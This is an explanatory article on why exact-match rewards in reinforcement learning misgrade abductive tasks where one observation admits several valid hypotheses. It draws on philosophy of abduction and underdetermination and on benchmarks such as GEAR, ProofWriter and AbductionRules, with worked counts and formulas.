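# Exact-match rewards and abductive tasks with several valid hypotheses

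## What is an abductive task, and what is an exact-match reward?

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as a doctor does from symptoms to a disease or a programmer from an error message to a bug. An abductive task gives a language model an observation, usually with some background facts or rules, and asks for a hypothesis that would explain it. The hypothesis may be a sentence, a missing fact, a general rule, a short program or a diagnosis. Researchers who train models on such tasks need an automatic way to score the answers. The simplest is the exact-match reward, which gives 1 if the model's answer equals the answer stored in the dataset and 0 if it does not. This works badly when an observation has several good explanations, because the dataset normally stores only one and the others score 0.

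### Abduction, deduction and induction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) opens with everyday examples. In one, someone comes down to a shared kitchen in the morning and finds a plate and cup, breadcrumbs, a pat of butter, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton. She concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack and was too tired to clear the table. A burglar who stopped to eat would also explain the mess, as would a housemate who laid out the dishes to make her think someone had eaten. She passes over these explanations because they seem contrived.

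Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", gave it a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces. Someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. In the kitchen example, C is the mess and A is the midnight snack, but the schema works equally well if A is the burglar. The conclusion is only that there is reason to suspect A, which can be true of two rival hypotheses at once.

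The same kitchen shows how abduction differs from the other two classic forms of inference, deduction and induction. Suppose that anyone who eats there at night leaves crumbs. If we know this rule and know that a housemate ate there last night, we can deduce that there are crumbs, and this conclusion must be true if the premises are. In induction, we would infer the rule itself, using only how often crumbs followed a night-time meal over many mornings. In abduction, we infer from the rule and the crumbs that the housemate ate there. That conclusion goes beyond the premises, and new information can undo it. For example, a forced window would make the burglar the better explanation, even though the crumbs would be the same.

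Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that Peirce's schema cannot describe how people come up with new ideas, since A already appears in the second premise. He then considered reading the schema as a filter that picks out the hypotheses worth investigating. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, as Peirce acknowledged, so the filter would let far too many through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible reply. A hypothesis can account for a fact, in the thin sense of entailing it, without explaining it satisfactorily, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do the latter. This is a fair reply to Frankfurt, but someone building an answer key would need there to be only one satisfactory hypothesis.

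### Generating a hypothesis and selecting one

Frankfurt's objection separates thinking of A from judging A against its rivals. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, bases its definition on the same split, which it takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In the first stage, generation, the reasoner starts from an observation and some background knowledge and produces a set of candidate hypotheses. In the second, selection, the reasoner picks the best of them, guided by qualities such as simplicity and coherence with what is already known. Most datasets test only one of these stages.

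ART, a dataset of everyday situations, has a selection version, in which the model picks the better of two explanations. *CEDAR-GRPO*, a training study by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), includes one of its items. Brad gazes into a fountain downtown and then walks away whistling happily. The model must choose whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. The correct answer in the key is the penny. One of the trained models chose the star, reasoning that Brad saw it reflected in the water, which is strained though not impossible. Selection can have a fixed key because the list of options is closed. The dataset's makers only have to decide that the penny is a better explanation than the star, and the model only has to output a 1 or a 2. Other possible explanations, such as Brad catching his reflection and liking his new haircut, don't affect the scoring because they aren't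 on the list.

In a generation task, the model has no list of hypotheses to choose from. In AbductionRules, a dataset of small artificial rule systems, the model reads some facts, some rules and a query, and has to supply a missing fact that would settle the query. In an invented example of the same kind, anything round and red is heavy, anything made of iron is heavy, and the ball is round. Either "The ball is red" or "The ball is made of iron" would show that the ball is heavy. Each is a single fact, and each needs only one rule.

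The admissible set contains every hypothesis that fits the observation and the background knowledge, which for the ball includes at least these two. The reference answer, which many papers call the gold answer, is the one hypothesis that the dataset stores as correct. In a carefully built dataset, the reference answer may be the only admissible hypothesis, but the form of the task doesn't guarantee this. The CEDAR-GRPO study assumes it by prompting for "the single missing fact". For ProofWriter, another rule-based dataset, the Salimi survey suggests that an item may have several plausible missing facts, and that this partly explains why models score poorly on the dataset.

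### What a reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, something scores it, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward. Training uses only this score, rather than having the model copy a reference answer as in ordinary supervised training, so it treats two answers with the same score alike even if they differ greatly in quality.

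Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes that number from an automatic check of the answer. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes it from a second model trained on people's preferences. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such checks, trace the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. Tülu 3 used an algorithm called PPO, which, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) recounts, trains a separate critic network to estimate how well the model is doing. DeepSeek-R1 used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Write $r_i$ for the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ for the group's mean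 reward and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage (*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026), so the reasoning that led to the answer also becomes more or less likely.

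When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about the ball, saying that it is red, that it is made of iron, that it is blue and that it is round. The reference answer is "the ball is red". An exact-match reward gives 1, 0, 0, 0, so the advantages are about 1.73 for red and −0.58 for each of the others. The iron answer is sound, but the update discourages it as strongly as the answer that repeats a fact already given. A checker that accepted both sound answers would give 1, 1, 0, 0, with advantages of 1 for red and iron and −1 for the other two.

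If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. They also present an idealised analysis of GRPO that holds for any reward of 0 or 1, and conclude from it that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, whether or not the checker is right.

### How exact match works, and why people use it

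*SpeCal* (2026), a paper on RLVR, has the usual formula. If $y$ is the model's full response, $\hat{a}$ the final answer extracted from it and $a$ the reference answer, then

$$R(y, a) = \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} = a]$$

where the right-hand side is 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In practice there are three steps, which Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes as extracting a substring, normalising it and comparing it with the reference. Normalisation removes differences that should not matter, such as capital letters, extra spaces or a final full stop. Where the answer is a list, for instance all the emotions that a text expresses, a variant called set match ignores the order and compares the members. Set match still has one reference answer, which happens to have several parts. It does not accept alternatives.

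Designers can also write the prompt so that a model that finds the right fact is more likely to produce the right string. For AbductionRules, the prompt in the CEDAR-GRPO study instructs the model to write one sentence, end it with a period and avoid paraphrasing beyond the style of the context.

Exact-match rewards are practical because comparing two strings takes almost no compute, needs no human annotator or second model as a judge, and gives the same verdict every time. Anyone who doubts a verdict can look at the two strings. Gupta and Joshi add that people have widely assumed such rewards to be hard to game, and cite PRIME, a training method whose developers call exact match unhackable. Most of this is reasonable for school mathematics. If the answer is 42, every correct answer is 42 in some notation, so the check only has to account for different notations.

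### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A false rejection is a sound answer that the grader marks as wrong. A false acceptance is an unsound or empty answer that it marks as right. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, the false-rejection rate is $P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1)$ and the false-acceptance rate is $P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0)$, where $r^*$ is the reward the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward the grader gives.

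Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general-science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Xin measured the effect of notation alone by rewriting reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and running them through four widely used checkers. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. A trailing full stop or a newline caused much of the false rejection. One checker also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a small relative error. When the reference answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

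Better software can fix these faults, because a rejected rewrite is still the reference answer in another form. But normalisation cannot turn "the ball is made of iron" into "the ball is red", because they are different hypotheses. The designer wants to reward any answer in the admissible set, while the formula rewards only one member of it. A model that keeps proposing iron will therefore get zero every time. Gupta and Joshi use the term "systematic" for this kind of error, which depends on a property of the response and not on chance.

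False acceptance is rarer under exact match, though how rare depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Random guessing on a two-option item earns the reward half the time. Salimi and colleagues show a response from early in their CEDAR-GRPO training that picks the correct option and already receives the maximum correctness reward, although its reasoning accounts for none of the three details in the observation. This is a false acceptance if the reward was meant for explaining the evidence, but not if it was meant only for choosing the correct option.

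### The charge of rigidity

Salimi and colleagues write in the 2026 survey's agenda for future research that exact-match signals are "often overly rigid for abduction because multiple hypotheses may be valid". They would still allow exact match as a basic signal where a canonical reference exists. They also suggest checking whether the observation follows from the hypothesis and the background knowledge (entailment), or whether running the hypothesis forward produces something close to what was observed (reconstruction).

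The survey covers all of this in one sentence and does not test it experimentally. It benchmarks current models on abductive tasks, but it does not compare training under an exact-match reward with training under a more permissive one.

The group's later study doesn't fill the gap either. The CEDAR-GRPO reward is the average of three parts. One is correctness, which a program checks by exact match, set match or running the model's code. A judge model (a language model used as a grader) scores the other two, which are how much of the evidence the reasoning covers and whether it runs from evidence to explanation. Salimi and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone, and compared results on eleven tasks outside the training data. On average across four models, training on the full reward raised scores by 7.4 points over the untrained models and by 2.7 points over correctness-only training,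 so correctness alone gained about 4.7 points. Rewards of this kind can therefore teach something useful. But the reward's rigidity had little chance to do harm, because only one of the seven training sources, AbductionRules, requires a missing fact in words. Four of the others require a choice or a verdict, and two require a program, which a grader can run.

More direct evidence comes from *GEAR* (2025), a framework for scoring abductive reasoning without reference answers. It criticizes benchmarks on the same grounds that the survey criticizes rewards: sound abduction can produce a hypothesis that differs from the gold answer, so a benchmark with a single gold hypothesis rewards label matching. It supports this with a simulation on 17,835 generated hypotheses, all consistent with the initial observations. When the experimenters checked them against up to four further observations, many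 failed, but a nontrivial fraction still passed, and these did not all make the same predictions.

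## Why can one observation have several correct explanations?

Evidence can rule out most hypotheses and still leave several that fit it, as happened in *GEAR*'s simulation. How many remain depends on what the observer has seen, what she already knows and what counts as a hypothesis in the task, and in a small enough puzzle we can count the remaining hypotheses.

### The admissible set

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, a suite of puzzles for testing language models, treat the admissible set as part of a larger hypothesis space. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for all the hypotheses that the task allows, $O$ for the observations and $B$ for the background knowledge, which in their puzzles consists of the rules. Then

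$$\mathcal{H}_O = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h \text{ and } B \text{ together account for } O\}$$

To account for an observation, a hypothesis must do more than be consistent with it. "The housemate owns a bicycle" is consistent with everything on the kitchen table, but it doesn't explain the crumbs. Peirce, quoted in the book chapter *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, wrote that an explanation must lead us to predict the observed facts, either as necessary consequences or "at least as very probable under ...". *GEAR* uses a strict version of this requirement for hypotheses that are functions from inputs to outputs. The function must return the observed output for every observed input.

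A further observation can only remove hypotheses from the set, while background knowledge can add or remove them. If we learn that the ball from the earlier example is blue, "The ball is red" is removed. If we learn that anything made of lead is heavy, "The ball is made of lead" is added. The set also depends on the designer's choice of $\mathcal{H}$, since a task that allows hypotheses of two facts has a larger admissible set than one that allows only a single fact.

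### How two right answers can differ

Suppose a desk lamp stays dark when someone flips the switch. The lamp needs a working bulb and a socket with power. The dataset's reference answer is "The bulb has burned out".

A model might write "The bulb is dead". This is the same hypothesis in other words, and exact match rejects it only because the strings differ. A paraphrase detector or a judge model can recognise that the meaning is the same.

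Two answers can also be logically equivalent without looking alike. "Either the bulb is faulty or the socket has no power" is true in the same circumstances as "It is not the case that the bulb works and the socket has power". Software can often handle this by converting both answers to a standard form or by checking that they agree in every case, but someone has to decide what counts as the same hypothesis. In one of the HypoSpace puzzles, the model is shown whether two parents and their offspring each have a trait, and it proposes a formula built from operators such as AND, OR and NOT. The grading program treats "x AND y" and "y AND x" as one hypothesis, but it merges only a few simple rearrangements, so it would count the two sentences about the bulb and socket as different hypotheses.

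This choice has a large effect on the count. Chen and colleagues describe an instance in which 40 formulas fit a single observation. They treat formulas with different structures as different mechanisms, even if the formulas always give the same outputs. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are only $2^4 = 16$ possible tables of outputs, and one observation leaves eight of them. GEAR, which separates two hypotheses only if some input makes them give different outputs, would therefore find at most eight.

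Answers may also differ in detail. "The filament broke when the lamp fell over" is more specific than the reference answer, and "Something is wrong with the lamp" is less specific. A matcher could accept every answer that implies the reference answer. It would then accept the answer about the fallen lamp, but also "The bulb burned out because a ghost touched it". Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, has pointed out that a theory which extends another has more ways of being false. A vaguer answer is less likely to be wrong, but it explains less. A better matcher can allow some differences in detail, but its designer must first decide how much unsupported detail to accept and how vague an answer may be.

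"The socket has no power" and "the bulb burned out" are real rival explanations, as iron and red were for the heavy ball. A judge model checking whether the socket answer matches the reference answer should reject it, so a perfect matcher would reject every rival.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If they bought some of both, there are four possibilities, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. If the reference answer is two oranges and six apples, four oranges and two apples is also correct, because it costs $10 too. Two oranges and five apples costs $9, so it is wrong, but it looks much more like the reference, and a similarity score would rank it higher. To grade these answers properly, the grader has to check them against the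 prices and the total, which makes the reference answer unnecessary.

Finally, several causes may hold at once. The bulb may have burned out the same day the socket lost power. The encyclopedia's other opening example is a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, aggressive children might seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, might cause both. All three could be partly true. In *Competition for Evidential Support*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman notes that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and he considers it an unsolved problem to say when two hypotheses do compete. If the reference answer lists both the bulb and the socket, a matcher can give partial credit to a model that names only one. But if the reference lists only the bulb and the model adds the socket, the matcher can't check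 whether the addition is sound.

### An example with numbers

GEAR gives an example in which each hypothesis is a function. The observations are the input-output pairs (1, 1), (10, 1) and (100, 1). One hypothesis is that the function reverses the digits, since 10 becomes 01 and 100 becomes 001. Another is that it divides the number by itself. It might also return 1 for every input, or look the answer up in a table that contains only these three pairs. We can compare the hypotheses' predictions for 12 and 0, two inputs that the example leaves out.

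| Hypothesis | 1 | 10 | 100 | 12 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Divide x by x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Always return 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look up the three pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | no entry | no entry |

Suppose we add a fourth observation, the pair (12, 21). Division and the constant both predict 1, and the old lookup table has no entry for 12, so only digit reversal fits all four pairs. A dataset with "reverse the digits" as its reference answer would look much fairer with all four pairs than with only the first three.

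Digit reversal is still not the only function that fits. "Drop any zeros, then sort the remaining digits from largest to smallest" also turns 12 into 21 and gives 1 for the other three inputs. It differs from reversal at 21, which it leaves alone. There are also infinitely many curves through the points. Before the fourth observation, every function of the form

$$f_c(x) = 1 + c\,(x-1)(x-10)(x-100)$$

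fitted the data, because the added term is zero at 1, 10 and 100. At 12 the function equals $1 - 1936c$, so the new pair leaves just one member of this family, the one with $c = -5/484$. But we can then add any multiple of $(x-1)(x-10)(x-100)(x-12)$ to that function and get a new infinite family that fits all four pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point: each new data point eliminates infinitely many curves and leaves infinitely many.

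The example also shows that whether two hypotheses are rivals or equivalent forms can depend on the inputs. Dividing x by x gives 1 for every number except 0, where it is undefined. On positive whole numbers it is equivalent to the constant function 1, and a checker that compares outputs would treat the two as the same. If 0 is a permitted input, they are rivals because they differ there.

### Counting block structures

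In the number example we can't list every function that fits. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the HypoSpace puzzles by making each puzzle's hypothesis space finite and having a program enumerate the admissible set. One puzzle shows a grid from above, in which a square is filled if its column contains at least one block and empty otherwise. The model has to propose a three-dimensional structure that matches this view. Blocks obey gravity, so every block above the ground needs another directly beneath it.

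Suppose the view shows four filled squares and the rules allow up to three layers. Gravity excludes gaps, so the only open question about a filled column is its height, which can be one, two or three blocks. The heights are independent of each other, so the number of structures that fit is

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 3^4 = 81$$

More generally, $n$ filled squares and $K$ layers give $K^n$ structures. Two of the cases that Chen and colleagues use have 27 ($3^3$) and 125 ($5^3$) structures.

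If the dataset stores one of the 81 structures as its reference answer, an exact-match reward accepts that one and rejects the other 80. A model that understood the task perfectly and picked among the 81 at random would earn the reward about 1.2% of the time.

Background knowledge also greatly reduces the number of valid hypotheses in this puzzle. Without gravity, blocks could float, and a filled column could have blocks in any one or more of its three positions. That gives seven options per column and $7^4 = 2{,}401$ structures consistent with the top view. The gravity rule eliminates 2,320 of them.

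More evidence shrinks the set further, by an amount that depends on the evidence. If we also learn that the structure contains 12 blocks, every column must be three high and only one structure is left. A total of five blocks leaves four structures, since one column is two high and we don't know which. A total of eight leaves 19. So whether a single reference answer is fair can vary between items in the same dataset, even when they share the same rules and kind of clue.

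Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in measurements from real yeast cells, which Costanzo and colleagues had published in 2016. The data record whether the cell survives when one or two of six related genes are disabled. Chen and colleagues enumerated the Boolean hypotheses that fit these results, and fewer remained as they added the experiments with two disabled genes. The set shrank by far the most when they added the experiment that disabled two genes the cell can lose separately but not together. At least seven hypotheses still fit all 13 results.

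### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle what we should believe. The classic source is the early twentieth-century work of the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two problems that are mixed together in that work.

One reason is that we can't test a hypothesis alone. It yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan,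 but no such planet existed, and general relativity eventually explained the anomaly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. In his example, someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street has an experience that conflicts with this belief. She can give up the belief, or she can change her mind about what brick looks like or where she is.

The definition of the admissible set for an abductive task includes $B$ because which explanations are admissible depends on background knowledge. AbductionRules states this knowledge in the prompt. The story about Brad and the fountain instead relies on what the reader knows about fountains and wishes, so two sensible readers may start from different admissible sets.

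The encyclopedia calls the other problem contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence may support several theories equally well. Duhem argued that even an experiment that refuted the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, because light might be neither. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the entry, argues that this problem has recurred throughout the history of science. For example, the evidence that supported Newton's mechanics in its day also supported the theories that later replaced it, but nobody had thought of them yet. Critics dispute how widely Stanford's argument applies. Still, the same problem may limit attempts to repair an answer key by adding reference answers, since annotators can add only the hypotheses they think of.

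Some philosophers reject the sweeping version of the underdetermination thesis. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the claim that all evidence necessarily underdetermines any theory "little more than speculation" and blames a poor account of induction. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival before he doubts a successful theory. Neither objection defeats the case against exact match, which requires only that the few sentences in the prompt leave several hypotheses open, even if all possible evidence would not. The block puzzle also meets Kitcher's demand, since it has 80 actual rivals.

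### Must abduction find the best explanation?

A single reference answer could still be right if abduction aims to find the best explanation and not just one that fits. Harman set out this view in 1965 under the name "inference to the best explanation". In the central passage, quoted in the chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, he accepts that several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, and says that we must be able to reject the alternatives before we are entitled to infer one. On his account, we infer that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. If the reference answer is that hypothesis, a model that gives a different one has failed, and a reward of 0 is correct.

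Some ranking is desirable because admissible sets contain many implausible hypotheses. The same chapter quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz on a trail of sandal prints across an empty beach. Someone probably walked there, but it is also physically possible that a cow wearing sandals left the prints, or that foot-shaped patches of sand decayed radioactively. Few people would want a reward that scored all these explanations equally.

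There is no agreed standard for which explanation is "best". In two sentences of guidance, Harman says the better hypothesis may be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or explain more, "and so forth". The chapter points out that he neither defines these qualities nor weights them, and that the weights might differ between contexts and between scientists. *GEAR* makes the same criticism of datasets, whose reference answers end up reflecting the annotators' subjective judgement. Its number example shows that a ranking can easily change between settings even when the evidence is the same. If the more general hypothesis is the one that covers more inputs, "divide x by x" beats "reverse the digits" in arithmetic because it also works for fractions, but reversal beats division in programming because it also works on text and lists.

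This doesn't make the standard arbitrary. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that qualities of this kind can resolve actual cases from scientific practice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions formal work that defines simplicity and coherence more precisely. A dataset's makers could adopt one of these measures, but they would have to say which one, and most prompts that ask for an explanation leave this out.

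Van Fraassen also objected that the best of the hypotheses we have considered may be only "the best of a bad lot", because we have no reason to think that the best possible one was among them. In a dataset, the hypotheses considered are the ones the annotator thought of. Theo Kuipers has proposed a more modest rule, under which we conclude only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others we compared. Under that rule, a reference answer gives no grounds for rejecting a hypothesis that the annotator never considered.

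Peirce's own writings suit a more open kind of task. He placed abduction at the start of an inquiry, as the source of hypotheses. Deduction is then used to derive predictions from each hypothesis, and induction to check them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. He was not entirely consistent, though. Salimi and colleagues quote him describing abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one, and report that most scholars emphasise the forming. The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, includes both, but it describes the choosing as selecting certain hypotheses "for further scrutiny", which more than one hypothesis can deserve. On either reading, a model succeeds if it offers a hypothesis that would explain the observation and is worth testing, whether or not it matches the annotator's.

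The geologist Thomas Chamberlin went further and wanted researchers to deliberately consider several hypotheses at once. In his essay on "multiple working hypotheses", which *Science* reprinted in 1965, he recommends this as protection against "parental affection for a favorite theory". GEAR follows Peirce in its definition of abduction and Chamberlin in scoring a whole set of hypotheses. By that standard, a model that produces only one good explanation has given an incomplete answer.

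The wording of a task can decide which of these views applies. If the block puzzle requires a structure that fits the view from above, all 81 answers are right. If it requires the structure with the fewest blocks, only the flat layer of four is right, and an exact-match reward is fair. The designer has then specified what "best" means, which Harman did not do. It is harder to see what the designer could specify for the heavy ball, since asking for the simplest explanation would not decide between red and iron.

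## How many sound explanations does grading against a reference reject?

If the reference answer for the heavy ball is "The ball is red", an exact-match reward rejects one of two sound answers. In the block puzzle, it rejects 80 of 81. These counts treat every admissible hypothesis as equally likely, but models don't produce them all equally often. The problem is small if models nearly always write the explanation the annotator had in mind, but they may rarely do so.

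Measuring the false-rejection rate requires checking both whether each model answer explains the observation and whether the reference grader accepts it. Most benchmarks report only one of these results, so the available figures are indirect estimates.

### GEAR's figure of 80%

The largest count comes from *GEAR*, which uses four benchmarks where a hypothesis is a short program. List Functions has rules that change lists of numbers, ACRE has rules about which objects switch a device on, and Mini-ARC and ARC-2025 have rules that transform small coloured grids. Nine models worked on 1,500 problems, each with one to four input-output pairs. For each problem, a model had to keep writing programs that fitted the pairs but differed from its earlier ones, until three had failed. A program failed if it did not run, contradicted a pair or mostly repeated earlier predictions.

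The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses. Of these, 4,346 broke the required format or did not run, and 28,159 contradicted at least one pair that the model had seen. The remaining 17,835, about 35%, fitted every pair that the model had seen.

The experimenters then checked these 17,835 hypotheses against up to four hidden pairs. They repeated each draw of hidden pairs five times, and a hypothesis passed only if it gave the right output for every pair in the draw. Even with four hidden pairs, the ACRE hypotheses that passed made about 1.5 different predictions per input on average.

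GEAR concludes that under existing evaluations "around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses are labeled incorrect". This number appears in the paper's introduction, but the simulation section graphs pass rates without deriving it. Presumably the 80% are hypotheses that fitted the visible pairs and failed the hidden ones.

If so, it doesn't measure exact match. In the digit-reversal example, "always return 1" was a reasonable hypothesis until the pair (12, 21) refuted it. A grader that compares program text would also reject a correct digit-reversal program because its variables have different names. A grader that uses hidden pairs accepts that program, but it also accepts the rule that drops zeros and sorts the digits, which is a different rule from the reference.

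Whether the 80% are false rejections therefore depends on which pairs count as evidence. All 17,835 hypotheses are admissible given the pairs the model saw, so every rejection is false by that standard, but the rejected hypotheses are wrong given all the pairs in the problem. The first standard is suited to rewarding good reasoning from the available evidence, and the second to finding a rule that works on new inputs.

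The way GEAR collected its hypotheses probably also raises the figure. If a model's first program is the dataset's own rule, every later program has to differ from that rule, and the hidden pairs are likely to eliminate many of the later programs. A model that gave only one answer per problem would probably pass more often. Requiring hypotheses to match every hidden pair also raises the figure, since a benchmark with one test case per problem would reject fewer hypotheses than one with four.

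### ProofWriter stores every valid answer

In a small enough task, a program can find all the sound answers in advance. Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, did this for theories made of facts and rules in simple English. Given a theory $C$ and a statement $Q$ that $C$ does not prove, the task is to find a fact $f$, other than $Q$ itself, such that

$$C \cup \{f\} \models Q$$

that is, such that $Q$ follows once we add $f$ to the theory. On its page for the dataset, the Allen Institute for AI (2020) asks "what single fact can be added to make the question true?", which sounds as if there were one answer. But the reference is a set. Each theory has a formal version with only a few individuals and properties, so the researchers could try every possible fact and let a theorem prover check whether $Q$ followed. They stored all the facts that worked, or "None" if there were none.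 For the heavy ball, the reference would contain both red and iron.

The model has to output the whole set, and the paper scores it in two ways. Accuracy is 1 if the set is exactly right and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. If precision $P$ is the share of the model's facts that are valid, and recall $R$ is the share of the valid facts that the model found, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose there are three valid facts and the model names one of them and nothing else. The answer's precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Its accuracy is 0, although it correctly answers the question on the dataset's page.

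In their 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models on 400 of these items and prompted them to give all the missing facts. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 21.5% accuracy and an F1 of 61.6 out of 100.

The survey may well be right that accuracy is low because an item can have several valid missing facts, but this doesn't show that the grader rejected sound alternatives to the reference. Because the reference contains every valid fact, a score of 0 normally means that the model missed one or added an invalid one. The gap between 21.5 and 61.6 shows that many answers were partly right. To estimate how often the grader wrongly rejected answers for someone who wanted just one explanation, we would need the share of answers with at least one valid fact, which the survey doesn't report.

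A model can be highly accurate even when a task has several valid answers. One that Tafjord and colleagues trained on the task got 93.5% of the sets exactly right, with an F1 of 97.3, on the test set from which the survey took its items. It had seen many examples in the same style, and most of its test items were easier than the survey's. The survey took equal numbers of items from proof depths one to five, where depth is the number of reasoning steps in a chain. In the full test set, 4,731 valid facts complete a proof of depth one and only 96 complete a proof of depth five. The trained model found about 99% of the depth-one facts and 78% of the depth-five facts.

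The full test set also gives a rough idea of how many sound answers a single reference would reject. It has 7,181 queries, of which 2,170 presumably have the answer "None", since that many entries have no proof depth. The other 5,011 queries have 8,058 valid facts in total, or about 1.6 each. Suppose the dataset had stored only one valid fact per query and a model gave one of the valid facts at random. With $k$ valid facts, the chance of a match is $1/k$. The average of $1/k$ is at least 1 divided by the average of $k$, or about 62%. So a single reference would reject at most 38% of these sound answers, a far smaller share than in the block puzzle.

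### AbductionRules allows only one

*AbductionRules* (Young, Bao et al., 2022) avoided the problem by controlling how many missing facts could explain each observation. Every rule has three conditions, and the animal or person in the observation meets exactly two of them. In one item, the observation is that the squirrel is round. The given facts are that it is kind and quiet, and one rule is that smart, kind and quiet things are round. The reference answer is "The squirrel is smart".

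The easier versions of the dataset have only one rule that could explain the observation. The hardest version adds two decoy rules with the same conclusion. One decoy replaces a condition that the squirrel meets with one that it doesn't, so it needs two missing facts. The other replaces all three conditions and needs three. An observation can then have several explanations, but only one consists of a single fact. The designers wanted models to prefer simpler explanations, and they built the data so that counting the missing facts always identifies the simplest one. The heavy ball could not appear in such a dataset because it has two explanations of one fact each.

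In the Salimi survey, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% under exact match on 250 items from the hardest animal version of AbductionRules, missing one. It scored 21.5% on ProofWriter. The survey attributes the high score to a short, tightly constrained target. Besides the number of valid answers, the tasks also differ in how many rules they require, since an AbductionRules item needs one and a ProofWriter item may need a chain of five.

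Exact match can still reject a right answer in AbductionRules because of its wording. Young and colleagues trained small language models on items about animals and tested them on items about people. All of these models scored 0% under exact match. Their outputs included answers such as "The Bob is small", which clearly identify the correct fact but carry over the "The" from the animal items. The researchers then accepted answers whose errors still left the fact identifiable. Under this looser grading, the model trained on the hardest animal version rose from 0% to 36.5% on the hardest version about people.

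### Choosing an explanation and writing one

A theorem prover can't check everyday explanations. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 50 items from each of 27 datasets. ART and e-CARE (a dataset of everyday causes and effects) each have a selection version and a generation version. On ART, average accuracy falls from 84.5% when the model picks an explanation to 38.2% when it writes one. On e-CARE, it falls from 82.8% to 47.5%. Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one.

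That may be true, but the grading changes along with the task. In selection, a program compares the model's choice with the key. In generation, a judge model compares the written explanation with the reference. The judge's instructions are to ignore differences in wording and detail if the underlying cause is the same, and to give 0 to any answer that names a different cause. This fixes the grading of answers like "The Bob is small", but rival explanations still get 0, even when they are sound.

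In one ART item, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off work, and later the couple have a relaxing evening on the couch. The more plausible of the two options is that they spent the day cycling at the lake. A model that had to write its own explanation might say they cleared out the garage. This explains the quiet evening just as well, but if cycling is the reference, a judge that follows its instructions must give it 0.

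Guessing between two options also makes selection look easier. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, a score of 84.5% means it knows 69% of the answers and guesses half of the other 31% correctly. On this assumption, lucky guesses account for about 15 of the 46 points lost on ART and 17 of the 35 lost on e-CARE.

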